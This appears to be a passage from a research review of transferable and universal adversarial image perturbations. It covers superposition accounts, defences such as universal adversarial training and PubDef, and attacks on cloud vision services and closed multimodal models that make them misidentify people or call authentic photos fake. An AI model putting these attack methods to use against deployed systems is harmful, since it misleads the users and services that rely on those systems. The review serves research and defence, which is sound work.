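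Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks on tasks like this one. The perturbations that an ordinary iterated attack found had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ones the formula predicts. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. To study transfer, the researchers changed how the evidence for different classes was correlated, using seven classes and two hidden dimensions:

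| Evidence for the classes | Transfer between separately trained networks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 33% |
| Correlated in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tend to occur together | 98% |

The correlations matter because a network does better if features that often occur together interfere little with each other. When the evidence was independent, many arrangements worked equally well, and each training run settled on its own arrangement. With the ring, the arrangements could differ in little except how the whole was rotated.

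The rise from 5% to 98% doesn't show whether the representation or the data causes transfer, because the researchers changed the arrangement by changing the data. In these linear networks, the angles between the feature directions also largely determine how the scores depend on the input. Two networks with the same angles compute nearly the same function, so we would expect them to share perturbations. The 5% result may be more informative, because those networks shared almost no perturbations even though they had learned the same task from the same kind of data with over 95% accuracy.

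For image classifiers, the evidence concerns the structure of perturbations rather than transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining eight. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and at 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy from 89% to 59%, so the mechanism is clearest in networks too inaccurate for practical use. However, a strong penalty on large weights produced a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

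Vision transformers trained from different random seeds had similar patterns of interference, in which visually similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together. Natural images may therefore restrict the arrangement somewhat as the ring did, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between image classifiers.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects robustness and vice versa. Their small networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer, the networks stored more features and became easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, as in the example above. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

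Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images perturbed by an iterated attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition also explains why networks can learn from the seemingly mislabelled training sets, because a new network could still learn something from a perturbation made of interfering but useful features.

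Neither paper shows how much of the transfer between practical models comes from superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

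### Attacks on inputs and on internal activations

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use such a pair to compare two kinds of attack. Let φ(x) be the list of H numbers in the first network's last hidden layer, and let its output be w · φ(x). For any invertible matrix Q, a second network can have the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

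(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

the same as the first network's for every input.

A perturbation δ of the input changes both outputs to w · φ(x + δ). The damage is identical, however much the activations differ. Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector a to the activations instead. The first output changes by w · a, while the second changes by

(Qᵀw) · a = w · (Qa).

The two changes are equal only if a and Qa have the same component along w. The most damaging a for the first network points along w. If Q is a random rotation, this a does cos θ times as much damage to the second network, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The cosine is typically about 1/√H in size, for the same reason that random noise is weak, and it is negative half the time. In a ResNet-18, the last hidden layer has H = 512 numbers, so the typical size is about 0.04.

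The researchers tested this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would cause 20 images of one class to be classified as another, and applied it either to the input or to one of several internal layers. Input perturbations fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations of internal activations fooled the source networks but generally failed on new ones. Those applied at the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because the networks' representations differ least there. The researchers also tested language models and models that take both text and images. Text attacks could transfer between these models, but attacks on internal representations transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

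So models don't need similar internal representations to share input perturbations. This is consistent with the work on superposition, in which rotating the hidden layer also leaves the input perturbations unchanged. But the derivation assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including perturbed ones, while training only makes them agree on natural images. Nakkiran constructed perturbed inputs on which separately trained ResNet-18s disagree. An explanation of transfer must still account for why such networks agree on so many of the inputs that ordinary attacks find.

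### Universal perturbations as features

Universal perturbations may work differently from perturbations fitted to one image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue that a universal perturbation is a feature in its own right and that the image acts like noise added to it. They fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of class scores. The perturbation dominates if the sum's scores correlate more strongly with the perturbation's scores than with the image's. To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores had the stronger correlation with the sum's in 96% of cases.

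When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum correlated with its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone. When the perturbation was instead fitted to a single image, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the image, even though the network gave the wrong label. A fitted perturbation therefore seems to produce evidence for its label only when combined with the image.

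If images act only as background, their content shouldn't matter much during the search. Zhang and colleagues trained targeted universal perturbations for GoogLeNet on ImageNet and on three other photo datasets, then tested them all on ImageNet. The perturbations trained on ImageNet had an average success rate of 59.9% over eight target labels, and the others averaged between 58.9% and 60.0%. White images and random noise worked less well, so realistic backgrounds still help the search.

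However, the feature in a universal perturbation may exist for only one network, even when the perturbation also fools others. Zhang and colleagues tried their sea lion perturbations on five networks. Apart from transfers between VGG-16 and VGG-19, the perturbations changed 35% to 60% of the labels on networks they weren't made for, but produced "sea lion" for fewer than 2% of images. Between the two VGG networks, they produced it for 13.7% of images in one direction and 44.5% in the other.

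Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, isolated the effect of universality by using the same type of search for one image and for many. They then repeated the random-target training experiment on photographs from ten broad classes. New networks reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images after training with image-specific perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%. The accuracy fell as the researchers fitted each perturbation to more images:

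| Images per perturbation | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

This may have little to do with useful features. If many training images contain nearly the same pattern, a network can memorise the pattern without learning anything that applies to clean images. A transfer test avoids this problem and gave a similar result. Among perturbed images that fooled the source, a second ResNet-18 or a VGG-16 was less likely to assign the target label to those with universal perturbations.

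The universal perturbations were, however, easier for people to interpret. When magnified, they contained shapes resembling birds, cars or the heads of dogs, and the patches that looked most like the target class were also the most effective on their own. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas image-specific perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Other networks therefore do not necessarily respond to patterns that people can recognise.

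These results suggest that searching over more inputs does not necessarily find a more general weakness. Averaging over images finds what they have in common for one network, but some of that may be specific to the network, like the universal direction in a network with random weights. To find a weakness that models share, an attacker has to search over models as well. Huang and colleagues searched over up to 64 CLIP encoders, and their targeted universal perturbations produced the chosen label on encoders outside the search. The much better transfer that Gupta and colleagues found between ResNet-18s may be partly due to their larger budgets.

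### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different steps. Two models share an input perturbation if they respond to the perturbed inputs in the same way. Non-robust features are one reason they might do so, since both models learn the same faint but predictive patterns. Superposition describes how a network may combine such patterns and which combinations an attacker can use. The results on clustered data are also consistent with these explanations, because the vulnerable direction there predicts the label, although a more robust classifier exists. Models can also have weaknesses they don't share, and a search that avoids the shared ones will find them.

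Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness by the data and the allowed perturbations, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, two image classifiers could learn the same predictive patterns and still share few perturbations, as the toy networks with 5% transfer did. The existing transfer experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because the changes in how the networks arranged their features came from changes in the data.

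In a better test, researchers would train many networks of one design on the same photographs, with the final layer's class directions fixed in advance. Some pairs of networks would have the same angles between these directions, and others would have different angles. The networks would need similar accuracy on clean images, and the researchers would have to check that the earlier layers hadn't cancelled out the imposed difference.

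If transfer depended on the angles between class directions, the representation would matter in its own right. If transfer didn't depend on them but still rose with how much one network could learn from another's perturbed images, useful features in the data would be the better explanation. Controlling the angles seems feasible, since Stevinson and colleagues have forced one class direction in a toy network to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

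## Attempts to train the shared weakness away

If many images and models share a weakness that lies in a few directions, training a network on a few examples of it should remove much of it, depending on how many directions there are. Suppose that 100 directions are equally useful to an attacker and that training makes the network robust along ten of them. A random perturbation from the 100-dimensional subspace still has about 95% of its length in the other 90 directions, so it stays nearly as strong. If there were only ten directions, the same training would remove the weakness completely. Defences therefore also test explanations of why the weakness is shared.

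### Retraining on ten universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on VGG-F, the network their perturbations had fooled most often. They computed ten universal perturbations for it and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data). Each image had a 50% chance of having one of the ten added. They scaled the added perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image, because full-size perturbations led to more overfitting.

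A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round of retraining, using ten perturbations made for the retrained network, gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the variety of universal perturbations. The subspace of curved directions contains many that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a network that resists some of them can still fail under others. This explains why the first round of training helped only a little, but not why the second didn't help at all. If each round had made the network permanently resistant to ten directions, the attacker would have had fewer left each time. The extra training probably made the network vulnerable to old directions again or to new ones. Similarly, new attacks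 still beat Go programs that have been retrained.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to a fixed pool of perturbations. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also predicts that such a network will resist only the perturbations it has seen. On this account the network learns ten patterns, whereas on the first account it learns to resist ten directions, including mixtures of them. Testing the retrained network on mixtures of the ten perturbations would help show which account is right. On either account, the remedy is to keep changing the perturbations during training.

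### Updating the perturbation during training

*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) keeps a single perturbation and updates it along with the network's weights, because computing a new one from scratch for every batch of images would be far too slow. For each batch, the method first adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the perturbed images, then changes the perturbation by one gradient-attack step that raises this loss. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

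The researchers compared several ways of training the same network design on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8. The last two columns give accuracy under a new universal perturbation and under a 20-step attack fitted to each image:

| Training | Clean images | Universal perturbation | Fitted perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
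| Adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal training removed nearly all of the universal weakness that the attack could find and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. This is expected if the weakness lies along only a few directions. The network was still easy to fool with perturbations fitted to individual inputs, so training can remove a weakness shared by many inputs while leaving most of the weakness at individual inputs.

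The results on ImageNet were weaker. With a budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. ResNet-101, a larger network, reached 74.4% under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated in small steps could keep up with the network's changing weights, but a later result suggests that it can. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, saved copies of a network during adversarial training and attacked them. Perturbations made on copies from up to three epochs earlier kept more than 93% of their effect on the current network. These perturbations were fitted to single images, but there is little reason to expect universal ones to lose their effect faster.

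Mummadi and colleagues' method relies on the fact that one perturbation shared across all images cannot cause a higher average loss than perturbations fitted to each image. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations fitted to each image, therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss from a shared perturbation, but the bound is loose. To tighten it, they divided each batch into groups and computed one perturbation per group.

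They measured robustness as the size of the smallest l-infinity universal perturbation they could find that caused 75% error. On CIFAR-10, this was 14.9 for an undefended network with 93.25% clean accuracy. With groups of 64 images, it rose to 22.7 without reducing accuracy, or to 44.1 when accuracy was allowed to fall to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training reached sizes at most about 5 smaller at the same accuracy. All of these methods beat retraining on a fixed pool.

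A test on street scenes, in which the network labels every pixel, helps explain why the two kinds of robustness differ. An attacker tried to make the network output one chosen scene. The smallest universal perturbation that succeeded had a size of 111.7 after grouped training and 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training. For perturbations fitted to each image, however, the size was 5.9 after grouped training and 11 after ordinary adversarial training.

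Mummadi and colleagues point out that a perturbation fitted to one image can erase edges as well as add new patterns. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because it can't depend on the image. Grouped training mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns. This fits earlier evidence that a universal perturbation acts like a faint picture of its own.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

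Universal training tests whether the weakness shared between inputs can be removed. To test the same for the weakness shared between models, one can measure whether a defence moves a network's decision boundary away from those of undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST and found that the distance between the boundaries grew only from 0.32 to 0.63, too little to stop transfer at the perturbation size they allowed. They concluded that the defence leaves the boundary roughly in place but spoils the gradients that an attacker would follow, an effect called gradient masking.

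Their account concerns adversarial training with one-step perturbations, the form Goodfellow's group introduced. A network that Shafahi and colleagues trained this way shows clear signs of masking. It classified 95.2% of images correctly under a one-step attack, more than it did with no attack, but none under the 20-step attack. Training with more steps is slower but gives real protection. When Zheng and colleagues went from one step to ten on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 22.3% to 47.1%, and training time rose from about 7 hours to 34.

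Shafahi and colleagues also attacked their defended networks with perturbations fitted on the ordinary network:

| Target's training | Clean images | Perturbations from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one step | 91.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 90.0% |

One-step training left a large shared weakness, as the boundary measurements suggest. Seven-step training removed nearly all of it. The last row is more surprising, because training against a single perturbation for all images also blocked perturbations made for individual images using another network. The directions that images share may overlap heavily with those that networks share. Perturbations from ordinary networks may also be so fragile that almost any serious hardening stops them. The result doesn't settle the matter, because all of these networks had the same design.

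### Training against a few public models

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) train a network directly against transfer attacks. They assume an attacker who can download public models but can't train one or send the target many trial inputs. The defender picks three or four public models as sources, uses them to compute iterated perturbations in advance, and trains a new network on the perturbed images along with clean ones. Some sources were trained ordinarily, others adversarially in the l-infinity or l2 norm, and others to withstand common corruptions such as blur.

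The researchers tested the defence with 24 public sources and 11 attack methods, 264 combinations in all. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most successful combination:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

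PubDef was trained against at most four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy against the worst of the others was lower than against the ones used in training by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Training with all 24 sources raised accuracy by only about one point.

The choice of sources mattered much more than their number. Leaving out the l2 source lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption source lowered it by 31.7. Training against either one alone gave more than 55% accuracy under the strongest attack. A network trained against an l2 source also resisted perturbations from l-infinity sources, but training against an l-infinity source gave little protection against l2 perturbations.

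Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations have a low-dimensional structure. For the same image, perturbations from two l2 sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, and those from two l-infinity sources averaged 0.23. Random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The similarities were lower among ordinarily trained sources, so the evidence for a few common directions is strongest for hardened models. Each comparison was also between perturbations of a single image, so the results don't show that different images share the directions.

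PubDef's accuracy falls to zero when the attacker has its weights. In the illustrative model with shared and private components, removing the shared component would have the same effect, because the private component alone does 95% of the possible damage. Nakkiran's perturbations that fool only one network show that such private weaknesses exist. PubDef seems to remove many of the weaknesses that public models share but leave those specific to itself.

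Alternatively, PubDef may have learned to recognise perturbations from public models while still relying on the features they exploit. Its high clean accuracy makes this plausible, since giving up useful features should lower accuracy. An attacker could test this by training a second PubDef network and using it as the source model. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a private source model might get past the defence.

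### Ensembles with dissimilar gradients

A defender can also train an ensemble of networks so that its members don't share weaknesses, and a perturbation that fools one should fail on the rest. TRS penalises similarity between the members' gradients and also makes their losses smoother. DVERGE, a related method, trains each member to resist the features that fool the others.

Making the gradients of an ensemble's members dissimilar gives only limited protection. Suppose that three members have perpendicular gradients of equal size. A step along the sum of these gradients has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each. An attacker who knows the ensemble can therefore fool all three members with a perturbation about 1.7 times as long as one member would require. If the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a model outside the ensemble, the cosine between that model's gradient and a member's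 must be extremely small to protect the member. The earlier calculation for ImageNet suggested that a cosine of 0.006 could be enough for a large perturbation to transfer.

Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison gives these ensembles little support. Both methods also used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest transferred attack was 66.7% for TRS and 59.6% for DVERGE, below the 68.8% of the best single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS reached 39.1%, against 32.8% for the best single network, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower. DVERGE, which was designed for CIFAR-10, barely learned CIFAR-100. Neither method was tested on ImageNet because training was too demanding. The attacks came from models outside the ensembles, so the results don't show how often attacks transfer between members of an ensemble.

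### Hardened models as sources

Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool and also make it a better tool for attacking others. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same designs, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, on 2,000 ImageNet images. The attack's l-infinity budget was 16, while adversarial training had used only 2. These are the targets' average accuracies:

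| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching to a hardened source lowered accuracy by about 6 points on ordinary targets and 35 on hardened ones. The targets' clean accuracies differ, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than those across a row.

Awad and colleagues propose that hardened models rely on features of whole objects, which most models share, and that ordinary models rely more on textures specific to each model. They mapped which pixels most influenced a hardened and an ordinary version of the same network. For a picture of an ostrich, the hardened version's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version's map highlighted feathers and patches of background. The maps give some support to this proposal, but they don't show that a perturbation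 transfers because it changes those features.

Earlier experiments varied the amount of hardening and found that more is not always better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted perturbations on ResNet-50s that had undergone adversarial training with different l2 budgets, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows how often three targets gave the chosen label:

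| Source's training budget | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

For convolutional targets, attack success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a strongly hardened source does not use fragile features that ordinary targets still rely on, so attacks made with it do not disrupt those features. Perturbations from an undefended source failed on strongly hardened targets, but more robust sources produced more successful attacks on them. The gain is smaller for untargeted attacks, for which *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found only a slight benefit from mild hardening.

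Shafahi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Perturbations fitted on their universally trained network, which was itself only slightly robust to such attacks, cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 22.0%. Perturbations fitted on the much more robust seven-step network left it at 77.4%.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak as a trade-off. As the training budget grows, the source's loss becomes smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less from point to point, so a perturbation depends less on the source's small irregularities. But the source's gradients also become less similar to those of ordinary targets. The effect of smoothness is larger at small budgets, while the loss of similarity outweighs it at large ones.

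They blame the loss of similarity on the perturbed training images, which lie outside the range of natural ones. If so, other changes to the training data should also reduce similarity. They tested four common techniques, including blending pairs of images and cutting out patches, and all four lowered gradient similarity and transfer. Networks trained with penalties that smooth the network without changing its data were better sources. Awad and colleagues used a single training budget, so their experiment could not have revealed a peak.

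These results suggest that adversarially trained models err less often but share more of their remaining errors, as was suggested earlier for smoother evaluators. In the illustrative model, if adversarial training shrinks each private component from 3 to 1, the cosine between two models' gradients rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Real training changes the shared component too, but the direction of the effect matches the 13.2% in Awad and colleagues' table.

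### Universal and transferred perturbations in 2026

Adversarial training still gives partial protection. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, most untargeted attacks barely changed the error rate of an adversarially trained network. However, the benchmark's source model was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the results for hardened sources suggest that this choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. In PubDef's tests, where the attacker could choose from ordinary and hardened sources, the best adversarially trained ImageNet network kept only 36.2% accuracy.

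Huang and colleagues tested hardened CLIP encoders that resisted a faint universal perturbation fairly well but did not resist a visible patch. Training on faint perturbations therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can change a small area of the image in any way.

Newer kinds of systems have been tested less. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, nobody had previously evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models. *LAMP*, which attacks models that take several images, tested its perturbations against defences designed for other threats. One, PatchCleanser, covers parts of an image in turn to remove a local patch, whereas a universal perturbation can spread over every pixel.

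## Tests on commercial and physical systems

In laboratory tests, researchers usually know the target model's training data, design and input size, but someone attacking a commercial system may know none of these. In the first tests on commercial systems, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, but they knew the training data because they had supplied it. Liu and colleagues then attacked Clarifai, an image-recognition service whose training data and model they didn't know, and made it mislabel many photographs.

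### Cloud vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger study on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They tested two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying people's gender. They varied the attack and the source network's design, depth and training, which gave 180 combinations. For each task, they applied every combination to the same 200 images, producing 36,000 perturbed images.

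These services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels don't match ImageNet's. The researchers therefore listed by hand the service labels that fitted each class. They counted an error if none of those labels scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose scores tend to be lower. Averaged over the attacks from ResNet sources, the error on objects was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the lists and thresholds. The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in error rates, and the attack method explained most of the rest.

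Some results matched laboratory findings. The one-step attack caused about 7 percentage points more error than the iterated attack, and attacks designed to find the smallest possible perturbation did worst. A universal perturbation did about as well as the iterated attack.

Other laboratory findings did not hold on the services. Simpler source networks were not better. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points. This doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who measured a source's complexity by how much its loss varies, not by its depth. No network design was consistently the best source, although an earlier laboratory study had favoured VGG. An attacker also can't choose a source by accuracy alone. Starting from pretrained weights made a source more accurate, but its perturbations caused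 about 2 points less error on the services. They did produce the source's own wrong label about 2 points more often.

Mao and colleagues also tested random noise. They changed every pixel value by 0.1 up or down at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew the pattern until it fooled the source model. These patterns caused 39.1% error at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon, well above the averages for the fitted attacks. They conclude that a perturbation's l2 length matters more than its largest change to any pixel. But this noise is about half as strong, per pixel, as the noise that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed to fool a network on most ImageNet images. Some of the errors in the study may therefore come from a general sensitivity to visible noise rather than from a direction that the source model and the service share.

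### Closed multimodal models

Most recent tests concern closed commercial models that take images and text. The attacker uses open image encoders to perturb a photograph until its embedding resembles that of a picture of something else, then asks the closed model to describe the perturbed photograph. Targeted attacks like this rarely transferred in 2016. The attacker fits a new perturbation to each photograph, so these tests measure transfer but not universality.

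*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports results for eleven closed models, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and an l-infinity budget of 16. The sources were three CLIP encoders, a small open multimodal model called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Each closed model described the perturbed photograph and the second picture, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success, meaning roughly that both descriptions had the same main subject. The table compares the paper's own attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier one on average:

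| Closed model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

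Two older attacks with the same sources and budget succeeded on an average of fewer than 1% of pairs across the first six of these models tested. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that a closed model is robust.

The three GPT-5.6 models were harder to fool than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 under both attacks, while the newest Claude and Gemini models were about as vulnerable as the older ones. The pairs and the judge were the same, so OpenAI's models probably changed in some relevant way. We can't tell from the success rates whether OpenAI replaced the image encoder, changed how it prepares images, or trained the model differently.

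Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested newer models with the same budget, but with 100 pairs and a success threshold of only 0.3. Their attack using four CLIP encoders succeeded on 60% of pairs for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B as sources raised the rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. Smaller budgets were less effective against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On these three models, the CLIP-only attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs with a budget of 8, and no attack exceeded 20% with a budget of 4.

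The attack's success rate on older models had been 99% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3.7. A different model judged the older models' descriptions, so the comparison across generations is rough, but it suggests OpenAI's models became harder to fool and Anthropic's became easier. Reasoning at length about an image didn't help much. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes detected odd artefacts in a perturbed photograph, but the attack still succeeded on 98% of pairs.

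The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had written for each second picture. All the keywords matched for only 20% of pairs on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also gives results for a similarity threshold of 0.8, at which the best attack succeeded on 17.7% of pairs for GPT-5.4 and 30.7% for Claude 4.7. In a typical success, therefore, the model gets the main subject wrong but does not fully describe the second picture.

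Small tests are also noisy. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 60% in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison but 68% and 69% in two other experiments with apparently the same settings. The rates for GPT-6 Luna in the same three experiments ranged from 58% to 76%. With 1,000 pairs, the new attack in the table averaged 75.0% on the first six models, about ten points below its average in the earlier test of step numbers, which used 100 pairs.

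### Simple attacks and unknown preprocessing

Simple attacks are sometimes enough. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran an ordinary iterated attack on several open CLIP encoders, with a budget of 8 and 15,000 steps. They perturbed photographs of ten public figures to make each person resemble each of the other nine, then asked four models to name the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the chosen wrong name least often, in 22% of cases, and Grok 4.2 most often, in 54%. The four models failed to give the right name in 84% to 96% of cases. With half the budget, they almost never gave the chosen name.

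In another test, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-known historical events to match the words "fake news", then asked six models whether the photographs were authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. This result is harder to interpret because the models may have noticed the tampering. When shown a different photograph beside its perturbed copy and asked which had been manipulated, models identified the copy by its visible noise.

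The attack was weaker on images that contain text. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32 to work on pictures of medicine boxes. The models can probably read the printed words even when the perturbation disrupts the rest of the picture.

A commercial system may also resize, crop or compress an image before the model receives it. *Latent Transfer Attack* describes ordinary pixel perturbations as fragile under such changes. For the strongest attack in the table, success on 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The attack randomly changes brightness and colour during its search, and without this step its success rate before compression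 or filtering would have been 67.5%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from ordinary browser interfaces, in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed panda as a dog. These examples show that perturbations can survive whatever processing those interfaces apply, but not how often they do.

The makers can change a model or its preprocessing at any time, so each of these rates describes a system as it was when tested. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which makes Grok. They had received no reply when they published in May.

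### Shared encoders and selective reporting

An attack may transfer to a closed model only because the model's encoder is closely related to the ones the attacker used. If so, models with unrelated encoders might not be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues expect their perturbations to work on any model whose visual representation is similar enough to CLIP's. They also note that image attacks meant to override a model's instructions or safeguards transfer much less reliably than attacks that cause misrecognition.

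*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, a 2026 study of multimodal agents that have to respect price limits, offers a rough test of this explanation. The attack it tested succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper calls these rounded figures preliminary. They suggest that much of the attack's success depends on the encoders being related, but that it still works fairly often on encoders outside the immediate family. Zhao and colleagues' gain from adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B also fits this explanation, although any two extra sources might have helped.

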